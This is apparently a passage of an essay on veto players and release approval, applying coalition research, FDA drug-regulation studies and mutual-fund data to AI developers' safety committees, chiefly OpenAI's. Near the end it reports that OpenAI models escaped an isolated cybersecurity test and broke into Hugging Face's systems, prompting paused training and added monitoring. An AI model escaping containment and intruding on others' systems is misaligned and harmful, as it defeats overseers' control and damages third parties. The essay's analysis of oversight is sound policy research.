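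Research on public finances supports the theory more. Among 19 rich countries, those whose veto players were further apart politically changed their budgets less. Countries with many veto players also tended to keep whatever deficits and inflation they already had, high or low. This is what we would expect if vetoes preserve the status quo whether it is good or bad, and a country with persistently high inflation gets little benefit from that stability.

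Comparing averages may also be the wrong test. *Constitutional rigidity matters*, a study of 94 democracies, treats the absence of strong vetoes as necessary for significant constitutional amendments but not sufficient, since a country may not want to amend its constitution even when it easily can. Countries with few obstacles should therefore vary widely in how much they amend their constitutions, while countries with many should all make little change. Similarly, a developer with no safety vetoes might release very little in a given year because it has nothing ready.

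All these studies measure how much governments change policy, not whether the changes are good. If a coalition passes seven fewer reforms a year, the missing reforms could have been mistakes or improvements. The statistics can help predict how strongly a veto will hold back decisions, but not how many of the blocked decisions would have been harmful.

### Bills that were settled in advance

Counting laws also leaves out what happens to each proposal in parliament. Däubler (2008), in *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, followed 341 bills on pensions, family benefits and similar entitlements in Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1987 and 2003. He measured the time from introduction to adoption and accounted for bills that failed or expired.

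Cabinets introduced 146 of these bills and governing parties' members of parliament introduced the other 195. About 96 per cent of the cabinet bills became law, compared with 25 per cent of the members' bills.

As the theory predicts, members' bills took longer and were less likely to pass when the government had more parties or when those parties had positions further apart. The number of parties predicted delay slightly better than the distance between them did, which fits poorly with the theory, under which parties in the middle should not matter. For cabinet bills, both effects were practically zero.

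Däubler also examined second chambers, which resemble a safety committee more than coalition partners do because they mainly review what others propose. A second chamber slowed members' bills significantly only when both the opposition controlled it and the bill legally needed its consent. In Germany, the need for consent varies from bill to bill. When the Bundesrat, the German second chamber, vetoed two labour market bills in November 2002, the government could still save one of them with another vote in the first chamber because that bill did not need the Bundesrat's consent.

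In the line example, a safety committee also needed different preferences and a binding veto to change the outcome. But even an opposed second chamber with a binding veto did not slow cabinet bills.

Däubler's main explanation is that cabinets settle their disputes before a bill reaches parliament. Civil servants draft it, consult interest groups and clear it with the coalition partners, and the cabinet may sound out the opposition if it controls the second chamber. Members of parliament do much less of this preparation. Cabinets may also avoid introducing bills that they expect to fail, or have friendly members introduce awkward ones. If they do, the 96 per cent success rate partly reflects which bills cabinets choose to introduce.

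Vetoes may therefore have influenced even the cabinet bills that passed smoothly. A coalition partner may have removed half of a bill before anyone outside the cabinet saw it. Däubler had no data on this earlier stage and so could not measure how many proposals were dropped there.

*Coalition bargaining time and governments' policy-making productivity* (Bäck, Bergman and Müller, 2023) provides some evidence that early negotiation helps. Coalitions that had bargained for longer before taking office made more economic reforms, and disagreement between their parties reduced their output less. Parties that bargain for longer may differ in other ways too, so the talks may not explain the whole difference. The talks also take time. A developer could do something similar by agreeing on test thresholds and release conditions with its safety committee before training starts. They would then settle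 disagreements at a point when a delay does less harm than it would with a finished model waiting.

One of Däubler's other predictions failed. He expected bills in areas where governments were under pressure to cut benefits, such as pensions, to pass faster if the most left-wing governing party was fairly close to the centre or right. Instead, members' bills on family benefits and care for the elderly, where the pressure was to expand provision, took longer under such governments. Däubler suspects that these bills asked for more generosity than the governing parties wanted. If so, a veto's effect depends on the direction of the proposal as well as who holds the veto. A cautious safety committee would slow a wider release but might speed up a plan for stronger safeguards.

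### Ganghof's objections

Ganghof calls it common sense that people with a veto will use it to pursue their interests. He doubts that the statistics confirm anything more specific. His reasons concern who counts as a veto player, what the players want and whether they are all alike.

Deciding who counts as a veto player is hard partly because researchers can change the list to fit the outcome. A British government with a comfortable majority once made concessions on pension reform, which is surprising if it was the only veto player. One scholar explained the concessions by counting the government as several veto players. Ganghof objects that a flexible enough researcher can always find such an explanation. The government might just have realised that its first plan would be unpopular or expensive.

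Minority governments also make it hard to decide which parties to count as veto players. Tsebelis argued that these governments usually sit near the centre and can find support on either side, so opposition parties don't need to be counted. But in Däubler's data, opposition parties sponsored about 17 per cent of the successful bills, alone or jointly with governing parties. Bräuninger and Debus (2010), in *The Sources of Bipartisan Politics in Parliamentary Democracies*, found that bills sponsored jointly by government and opposition make up a considerable share of those that pass in parliamentary systems generally.

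#### Measuring what players want

To apply the theory, researchers need to know which policies each player prefers, but they usually have only a rough left-right score. Ganghof distinguishes the outcomes people want from the policies they think will produce them. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts, although they had not generally favoured lower taxes for the rich. According to Ganghof, they did so because the American reform changed finance ministers' beliefs about what high rates would do. If beliefs can converge between countries in this way, they can also converge between the veto players within one country, in which case the number of vetoes hardly matters.

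Absorption is also limited because veto players who share a goal can still prefer different policies. German politicians and constitutional judges both believe in taxing different kinds of income equally. But politicians have to consider budgets and elections, so they nearly always favour some unequal treatment, while judges have to consider what the law permits. The court therefore became an important veto player on tax even though it shared the politicians' principle. Similarly, a board might appoint safety experts who share its hopes for the company but disagree with it about releases, because their job is to answer for the risks.

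Ganghof also asks whether Tsebelis's 1999 test could have failed. If parties further apart had passed just as many labour laws, defenders of the theory could have blamed the crude left-right scores. He concludes that such a test can neither refute nor confirm the detailed theory, and suggests treating the theory as a framework that produces testable claims only when combined with assumptions about what the players want.

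#### Players who want credit

Tsebelis assumes that a veto player accepts any proposal it likes even slightly better than the status quo. But politicians also care about who gets credit. An opposition party may reject a small improvement because voters would reward the government for it. A junior coalition partner may accept a small loss to show that the coalition works.

Ganghof expresses this as a "sacrifice ratio", which is the furthest a new policy can be from a player's ideal point before the player refuses it, divided by the distance from the ideal point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is always one.

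In the earlier example of a release decision, the status quo is 0 and the safety committee's ideal point is 3. If the committee's ratio is 1, it accepts anything up to 6. If it fears blame for accidents and its ratio is 0.6, it accepts a release at most 1.8 from its ideal point, so the chief executive can get only 4.8. If its members own shares in the company and the ratio is 1.2, they accept up to 6.6. The committee has the same legal power and the same opinion about the best release in all three cases. Employment contracts and the handling of accidents could therefore change a committee's decisions as much as replacing its members would.

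Veto players can differ in this way even when their formal powers match. In the Australian Senate, small parties with no chance of forming a government have often held the deciding votes. They gain little by making the government fail, and they take care not to look obstructive. A large opposition party with the same votes would have more reason to block bills. Yet some indices of veto power just add up the obstacles in each country, giving the seventh the same weight as the first. Ganghof notes that these indices include from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so researchers who try several will probably find one that fits their theory.

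#### The replies

Later work has answered some of these objections. Angelova and colleagues took party positions from manifestos, which change from one election to the next, whereas Tsebelis had relied mainly on fixed expert ratings. They also report a study of minority governments in which the veto player model performed considerably better once researchers counted the opposition parties that supported the government. *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change* (König and Debus, 2010), the closing chapter of a book on the theory, groups the newer research into work on identifying players' preferences, interpreting more complex veto systems and modelling strategic behaviour.

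These are reasonable replies, but they make the theory harder to use. Researchers using the original version needed only a list of governing parties and their left-right scores, whereas the improved version requires them to know who supports whom on which issues and what each party gains from being seen to agree. And unless researchers settle on the list before they look at the results, they can still change it to fit the outcome, as Ganghof charged.

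*Equilibrium Veto Players* (Ganghof and Eppner, 2016), a study of 21 democracies from 1955 to 2015, argues that institutions with equal formal veto power constrain governments to different degrees, and that the more restrictive ones are more likely to be weakened or abolished. The vetoes that survive long enough to appear in the statistics may therefore be the milder ones. A company can abolish a committee much more easily than a country can abolish a second chamber, so a strict safety veto may not last unless something outside the company protects it.

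### From coalitions to companies

The result that applies best to AI developers is that a veto player's preferences matter when others cannot act without its consent. This result appears in both studies that separated governments by type, and Däubler's results on second chambers are consistent with it. The size of the effect is much harder to apply. The 32 per cent drop compares governments whose parties nearly agree, including single-party ones, with some of the most divided coalitions in Western Europe, and nobody knows where a developer's board, chief executive and safety staff would fall on that scale of disagreement.

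Nobody has measured the preferences of veto players at AI developers either. Parties publish manifestos and vote in public, while a developer publishes one safety framework for the whole company, and its internal disagreements mostly stay private unless someone resigns. Coalition partners often want to move policy in opposite directions, which can leave no change that both would accept. People at a developer usually all want some release and differ over how wide it should be, so a compromise should be easier to find. But they may also disagree about whether the model is dangerous at all, and left-right scores don't measure that kind of disagreement.

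There are also very few developers, whereas Angelova and colleagues had 291 yearly observations from 13 countries. Suppose a company makes ten major releases a year and a new veto cuts that by a third. If releases otherwise vary only by chance, a researcher would need about 12 years of records both before and after the change to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. If five similar companies adopted the veto at once, about two and a half years on each side would be enough, but a new generation of chips or a price war in that time could change the number of releases by more than the veto did.

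The number of releases is a poor measure of change because a company can put out one model in six versions or save a year's improvements for a single launch, whereas a legislature that passes few significant laws has clearly changed little. A company also cannot take back published weights the way a parliament can amend a bad law the following year.

Däubler's method of following each proposal suits a company better than counting final outputs. A developer could track every model from the day someone first suggests releasing it, recording the original plan, each change reviewers demanded, and the date the model was released or abandoned. The record would have to start before the formal review, because otherwise it would mostly contain the company's equivalent of cabinet bills.

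## What approval bodies in other fields have blocked and delayed

Records of legislation show how much vetoes slow change, but seldom whether the changes they prevented would have been good. Researchers have better evidence on medicines. A drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps off the market may be on sale in Britain, where doctors can see how well it works. When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, it often has to add warnings or withdraw it later. For fifty years, economists and political scientists have therefore had at least some evidence for their arguments about how often the FDA keeps out good drugs and how often it approves dangerous ones.

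### The blocking of thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Under a 1938 US law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it unless the agency rejected the application within sixty days. Inaction therefore counted as approval, much as it does when a company's release goes ahead unless its directors stop it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked thalidomide on the grounds that its testing was inadequate, and President Kennedy later gave her a medal.

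The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), attributes the outcome to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should count on. The block also covered only sales. Companies could still give doctors unapproved drugs for research, with almost no supervision. About 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets, and some 20,000 patients took the drug. Doctors had no legal duty to tell these patients that it was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken thalidomide from American sources. A safety veto at an AI developer would have a similar gap if it covered public release but not internal use or early access for selected customers.

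In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. The new rules let the FDA veto drugs earlier and on more grounds, but also made drugs slower and more expensive to develop. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages to apply for approval of a new drug in 1958, and about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes for an anaesthetic in 1968.

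### What the 1962 rules cost

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, tried to add up the gains and losses from the 1962 drug rules. He reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors about useless drugs before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors found out. But demand four years after a drug's introduction was about the same as at the start, so he concluded that the rules had little waste to prevent. He also found that companies introduced far fewer new drugs after 1962, and that demand for those drugs was lower. He blamed the lower demand on new limits on what companies could claim, which left doctors with less information.

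In Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the rules saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million a year by leaving them with fewer drugs and less information, and about $50 million through weaker price competition. The estimated net loss was $250–350 million a year.

These figures leave out safety, which Peltzman handled separately and much more tentatively. He compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major new treatments, although nobody knew how often either would happen. He thought it safest to conclude that the rules had so far neither prevented much harm nor held back any extraordinary treatment. He still suspected that the country would be better off accepting more risk of disaster to get new treatments sooner. His estimate is therefore weakest on how much rare disasters should count,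 the question that matters most for a safety veto.

#### The objections

FDA officials attacked the estimate at Senate hearings in 1973, pointing out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Peltzman had allowed for this by estimating how innovation normally responded to growth in demand and showing that the relationship changed after the new law. The officials also said that the number of important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that judgements of importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a statistically significant change.

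Peltzman's use of demand to measure a drug's value is harder to defend. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, mentioned a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought it should hardly be used. If doctors can't tell that a drug is useless, demand for it will be high even after four years, and Peltzman's method will count it as valuable. Seidman notes that doctors generally learn little from experience unless they run large controlled experiments. The saving on useless drugs could therefore have been well above $100 million. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it took a model's sales as proof that the release had done good, especially if the harm fell on people who weren't customers.

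Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that the losses he counted included drugs that companies had never developed because of the rules. The FDA insisted that no significant drug "known to be safe and effective" was missing. Seidman calls this close to a tautology, because the agency regarded a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough for approval. By that standard, the agency could hardly ever find that it had wrongly blocked a drug.

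#### The comparison with Britain

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the individual drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States had fallen well behind. British doctors considered many of the missing drugs important, while American doctors mostly had not heard of them. Britain had seen somewhat more harm from new drugs, but Wardell judged this small compared with the benefits and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good.

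Two of the missing drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, were beta-blockers, which treat heart conditions. They had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs than the beta-blocker available to Americans, so they suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take the older drug. A count of wrongful blocks made in 1973 would probably have included practolol, but its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes.

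FDA officials took Wardell's work more seriously than Peltzman's. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several staff members told Seidman that a single official had been able to block them. This official distrusted drug companies' claims and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency's managers began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970, and in 1974 Wardell testified that the FDA had "improved markedly". Congress had not relaxed the 1962 rules, so at least some of the delay came from how the FDA applied them and who had the power to refuse. In the line example, this official resembles a safety committee with an ideal point close to zero.

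More recent evidence also suggests that delay can be very harmful. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. A pandemic is an extreme case, since each month of delay does far more harm than it would for an ordinary drug. Mulligan also notes that, even outside pandemics, patients waiting for an approved treatment often turn to substitutes outside the FDA's control. These may be unsafe or useless, and any harm they do is also a result of the delay.

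### A different threshold for each disease

Peltzman and Wardell asked whether the FDA was too strict overall. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out how strict it should be for each disease. Researchers conventionally design drug trials so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones.

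In their model, a new drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and both are equally likely before the trial. Approving a useless drug costs each patient *c*₁, and refusing one that works costs each patient *c*₂. They estimate *c*₂ from the severity of the disease:

*c*₂ = (*D* + *YLD*)/(*D* + *N*),

where *D* is the number of deaths from the disease in a year, *N* is the number of people living with it, and *YLD* is the years those people live with disability, weighted by how bad the disability is. The result is near 1 for a disease that quickly kills almost everyone who has it, and near 0 for a mild one. Applying the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment gives *c*₁ = 0.07, which they use for every drug.

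They also count harm during the trial. Participants may be taking a useless drug with side effects, and if the drug works, a larger trial makes every other patient wait longer for it. Finally, they find the combination of trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity (*c*₂) | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
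| Best chance of approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance of refusing a drug that works | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The pass marks follow from the rule that a regulator should approve a drug after its trial if the probability that it works, multiplied by *c*₂, is greater than the probability that it doesn't, multiplied by *c*₁. A drug for pancreatic cancer should therefore be approved if it has more than about a 9 per cent chance of working (0.07/0.78), and a drug for prostate cancer if it has more than a 58 per cent chance (0.07/0.12). The threshold is lower for pancreatic cancer because patients lose far more by missing a drug that works than by taking one that doesn't.

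*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent, but the paper's estimates are 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The 2015 version found the usual limit too strict for 20 of the 25 leading causes of death examined and too lenient for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. Relaxing the limit for every drug would therefore help where it is too strict but make the problem worse where it is already too lenient.

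The results depend a good deal on the assumption that half of the drugs in these trials work. If only one in ten did, the optimal chance of approving a useless drug in a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would fall from about 28 per cent to about 8 per cent, which is still more than three times the conventional figure. Using the same *c*₁ for every drug is also crude, since some drugs have far worse side effects than others.

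Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the FDA now offers guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials, as it has for medical devices since 2010. These methods combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. Using them would replace the assumption of equal odds with a better-informed estimate. But the guidance is mainly about drawing conclusions from trials, so someone would still have to decide how bad each mistake is.

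An AI developer could likewise set different thresholds for different releases, but the costs would be harder to estimate because there are no national statistics on harm from AI releases like those on disease. The two cases also differ morally, because a dying patient who takes a risky drug mostly risks their own health, while a customer who wants a more capable model may put other people at risk.

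### Approvals made just before a deadline

Giving a veto holder a deadline can limit the delay a veto causes. Congress did this in 1992 with a law that charged drug companies fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers and decide faster. The target became six months for the most important drugs, and twelve months, later ten, for others. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, by 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

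The drug review deadlines changed when approvals happened. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that a high-priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals did not bunch this way before the deadlines were introduced.

Researchers disagree about whether the rush made approvals less safe. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, a prominent safety notice on the label. The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections but said that the FDA's records contained errors too. His new figures were 15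 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. With numbers this small, reclassifying a few drugs can change the percentages noticeably.

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, controlling for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers suspect that the final stage of review suffers most, when officials settle the wording of labels and plans for managing risks.

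Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this too in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. With so few withdrawals to study, the size of any deadline effect remains very uncertain.

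#### The December surge

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for surges in drug approvals when no formal deadline applied. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued about 19 per cent of their approvals in December, more than twice the share of an average month. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but not before the Lunar New Year, while Asian approvals showed the opposite pattern. Cohen and colleagues think that officials were trying to finish pending work before a break.

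Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than others for the same disease approved in the same year. The American result was only marginally significant in that comparison, but Europe showed a similar pattern. December drugs were no more novel than others, so officials do not seem to have saved the hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs that were *due* for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than usual, so companies do not seem to have timed their riskiest applications for that month either.

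Cohen and colleagues made a rough estimate of the harm. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approved 77 drugs in an average December, and a drug approved in another month had about 1,200 reports of adverse effects. If December drugs had 20 per cent more, that is roughly 18,500 extra reports a year. About 7.6 per cent of American reports involved a death, which implies about 1,400 extra deaths. Under other assumptions, the estimate is as high as 9,000. These figures could be far from the true numbers, because a report shows only that someone suspected the drug.

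Even if they are right, the rush may not have been bad for patients overall. If regulators are normally too strict, a careless December review could bring good drugs to patients who would otherwise wait. Cohen and colleagues could not measure those benefits and say the net effect is unclear. But they argue that a regulator that wants to be more lenient should not base that leniency on the time of year. They suggest holding approvals from busy periods for a second look before they take effect. A developer could do the same with approvals granted just before a product event, when the release team is most impatient.

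The result of missing a deadline matters at least as much as the deadline's length. An FDA reviewer who misses the modern deadline damages the agency's record and may put its fees at risk, but the drug stays off the market. Under the 1938 law, a drug went on sale if the agency failed to act. If an AI company released every model that its safety committee hadn't blocked within thirty days, the committee would have much more reason to rush, or to refuse as a precaution.

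### Which mistakes officials get blamed for

A patient injured by a new drug can appear at a hearing, but someone who died because a good drug came two years late is much harder to identify, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, said that there had been too many hearings criticising drug approvals in the previous ten years to count, but that he could not find one in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Seidman adds that politicians wanted press coverage, and a congressional staff member told him there was "no sense in having hearings" without it.

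Officials who expect this treatment have a reason to delay. They can ask for another study, and nobody will blame them for the patients who go untreated in the meantime. They can also share the risk by consulting outside advisory committees. One FDA official quoted by Seidman said the agency sought so much outside advice as a way of "broadening responsibility". Laboratory experiments suggest that people take less care when they share responsibility, but Seidman gives no evidence on whether the committees had that effect.

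The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that the pressure on the FDA was toward approval, and that industry applied a thousand times more of it than consumer groups did. The December surge fits that view better, since hurried officials approved more drugs instead of postponing decisions. Cohen and colleagues explain that an approval counts as visible output, while nobody can see the injuries that a refusal prevented. Companies and patient groups protest a refusal at once, but the side effects of a bad approval may take years to emerge. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that anyone can see immediately when an agency misses a deadline, whereas careless decisions may harm its reputation only slowly.

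Whether officials lean towards blocking depends largely on which mistakes other people notice and how soon. In the 1970s, the FDA had no binding deadlines for new drugs and faced repeated hearings about its approvals. After 1992, it depended on fees tied to deciding on time, and commentators judged it by how many drugs it approved.

At an AI company, a safety committee's wrongful blocks are probably more visible than its wrongful approvals, because colleagues notice a lost launch at once, while the harm from a release may not appear for months. The committee's position therefore looks more like the FDA's after 1992. A government body that could veto releases would face journalists and legislators after every accident, so its position would be closer to the FDA's in the 1970s. If this is right, the internal committee is more likely to be too lenient and the government body too strict, although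 a company with a badly damaged reputation could also become very cautious.

### How a drug regulator differs from a release committee

Drug trials measure harm in people before approval. A trial with a thousand patients should reveal whether a drug commonly damages the liver, and warnings added after approval mostly concern effects too rare or too slow for the trial to detect. Tests of an AI model mainly measure what it can do. The harm it causes also depends on how many people try to misuse it and how well they adapt to its safeguards, which no test before release can measure directly. A release committee is therefore likely to make more mistakes than a drug regulator with equally good staff, both in approving harmful products and in blocking safe ones.

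The FDA's decisions also bind every company that wants to sell the drug in the United States, while a developer's committee binds only its own company. If a rival sells a comparable model, a veto prevents less harm than a drug ban would, and customers lose less if the veto is a mistake. The drug studies may therefore overstate both the benefits and the harms of one developer's veto.

Since 1962 the FDA has judged drugs on effectiveness as well as safety. Some of the drugs it rejects don't work, so the public loses little without them. An AI safety committee sees fewer useless candidates, because companies rarely try to release a model they think is useless. When the committee wrongly blocks a model, users are therefore more likely to lose something useful.

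Wardell wanted the FDA to rely less on a single decision to approve or refuse, and more on supervised release with close monitoring. That advice suits an AI model that the developer can switch off, but not one whose weights have been published.

### Mutual funds and missed investments

Drug regulators make too few decisions to provide a good test of how many people should have to approve each one, and their rules vary little from case to case. Investment funds make far more decisions, and some let individual managers pick shares while others require several people to agree.

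In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) tested a model of how the structure of decision-making affects mistakes, using more than 150,000 decisions about shares by 609 mutual funds. Buying a share that does badly is the equivalent of a harmful release, and passing over one that does well is the equivalent of a wrongful block. Csaszar found that a fund's decision structure affected how many investments it made and how often it made each kind of mistake. This supports the basic idea of Sah and Stiglitz's two-reviewer model, that the arrangement of reviewers matters as well as their individual skill.

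Funds are a good place to study missed opportunities because a share still has a price after a manager rejects it, so anyone can look up what it would have earned. There is no such record for an unreleased AI model, although the company could learn something by following a rival's similar model.

A fund also risks much less on each decision than an AI developer does. It can sell a bad share the next day, and it can't lose more than it paid. It can therefore try many investments and judge its approval rule by the average result. Csaszar's data contain an average of nearly 250 decisions per fund. A developer makes far too few releases to judge a rule this way, and one disastrous release could outweigh all the others.

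## What AI developers' safety vetoes have stopped or delayed

Outsiders usually learn that an AI developer has held back a model only if the company announces it or someone has to testify about it in court. The public evidence therefore comes from about a dozen cases, most of them at OpenAI and most from 2026.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for such evidence. Every developer would say publicly who inside the company can stop a training run or a release. A good answer names the person who owns the decision, gives the date the arrangement began, includes a number that someone else can measure, and describes a stop that the company has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never stopped anything can still pass by admitting it.

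They care most about how many decisions changed after being challenged. A count of stops is harder to interpret, because frequent stops could mean that reviewers are vigilant or that earlier checks let too much through. Counting changed decisions would also capture a veto that narrows releases without refusing any, like the veto held by the committee at point 3 in the line example.

Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that each decision carry a person's name so that a committee can't obscure who is responsible. Naming people could make them overcautious, as blame did at the FDA in the 1970s. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any later review judge how the person made the decision, not how it turned out. Otherwise, they warn, the person would act like a surgeon who keeps the death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

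### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board has been able to hold back releases since 2023. In September 2024 the company gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed, as Peters reported for The Verge. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, so it relies on information from the people whose plans it is judging.

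Since restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has had two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company, and the safety committee belongs to the Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's three other members were on both boards.

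In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. Like Kolter, he is only an observer on the company's board. If the other members haven't changed, three of the committee's five members are company directors, compared with three of four before. Under simple majority voting, those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

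The company's charter requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety. But the same three people also help to run the business, so their views on a release are probably close to the board's. A committee with the same ideal point as the board would be absorbed, meaning that its veto would not constrain the company any further.

#### Consent or only a power to halt

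It isn't clear whether an OpenAI release needs the committee's agreement or goes ahead unless the committee halts it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who opposed the restructuring, says the committee is supposed to have an effective approval right over OpenAI's safety decisions. The right comes from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a release goes ahead unless the board steps in, but OpenAI wrote that document before the restructuring.

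Kolter's testimony suggests that releases do need the committee's agreement. In May 2026, he testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed releases many other times. Such requests would probably not delay a release unless the company was waiting for the committee to finish.

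This testimony is the best public evidence that an added safety veto has changed an AI company's releases, because the committee's chair gave it in court. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its power. Kolter also said there had been no pushback, which could mean that managers respect the committee or that it has only asked for delays they were happy to accept.

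The number of formal delays, two in 20 months, doesn't show whether they were justified. If the committee reviewed 20 major releases in that time, it delayed one in ten. In the earlier example with 100 candidate models, the second reviewer refused a similar share of the models it saw, and more than nine in ten of those refusals were wrongful blocks. If more of the candidates had been harmful, most of the refusals would have been right.

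The informal requests are closer to what Rosenbacke and colleagues want to count, since they are challenges that came before any stop. However, Kolter didn't say how many there were or whether the extra data changed any decision.

The committee may also lack the means to check what OpenAI tells it. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company, not the committee. The theory of veto bargaining suggests that a veto holder who can't check the proposer's account will either accept it or refuse good releases out of suspicion. Christiano's appointment should help, since he has worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government, but one expert can't repeat the work of a testing team.

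### What OpenAI has held back

OpenAI has itself announced several delays besides those Kolter described. It did not name the person or body responsible for any of those announced delays from 2026.

| What OpenAI held back | How long | Who decided | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model with published weights, July 2025 | Under four weeks | Sam Altman announced it | More safety testing |
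| Two models, before May 2026 | Not public | The safety committee requested it | Not public |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, summer 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Nobody named | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | 27 days from the first warning to release | Nobody named | More refusals, limited access |
| Training and testing of its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | Nobody named | Two more barriers to the internet |
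| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | About seven weeks until a newer model came out | Nobody named | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead |

OpenAI's 2025 delay of its open-source model is the only case in which a named person, Sam Altman, took public responsibility. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* described the delay as indefinite, but OpenAI published the model that August. As chief executive, Altman could postpone the release without anyone else's veto. The case shows that a developer can be cautious without an added veto player, particularly before publishing weights.

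#### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had been very costly and had greatly delayed its research. Monitoring alone increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 per cent.

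Astra, which was not involved in the incident, raised a similar worry. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That doubt was enough to trigger tighter restrictions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not show that they hadn't.

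This rule gives testers some of the power of a veto holder. If they report that they are unsure, the company has to add safeguards before a release, though testers can't refuse the release itself. The rule's effect depends largely on how strictly managers follow it, since it doesn't stop them from deciding that the doubt has gone.

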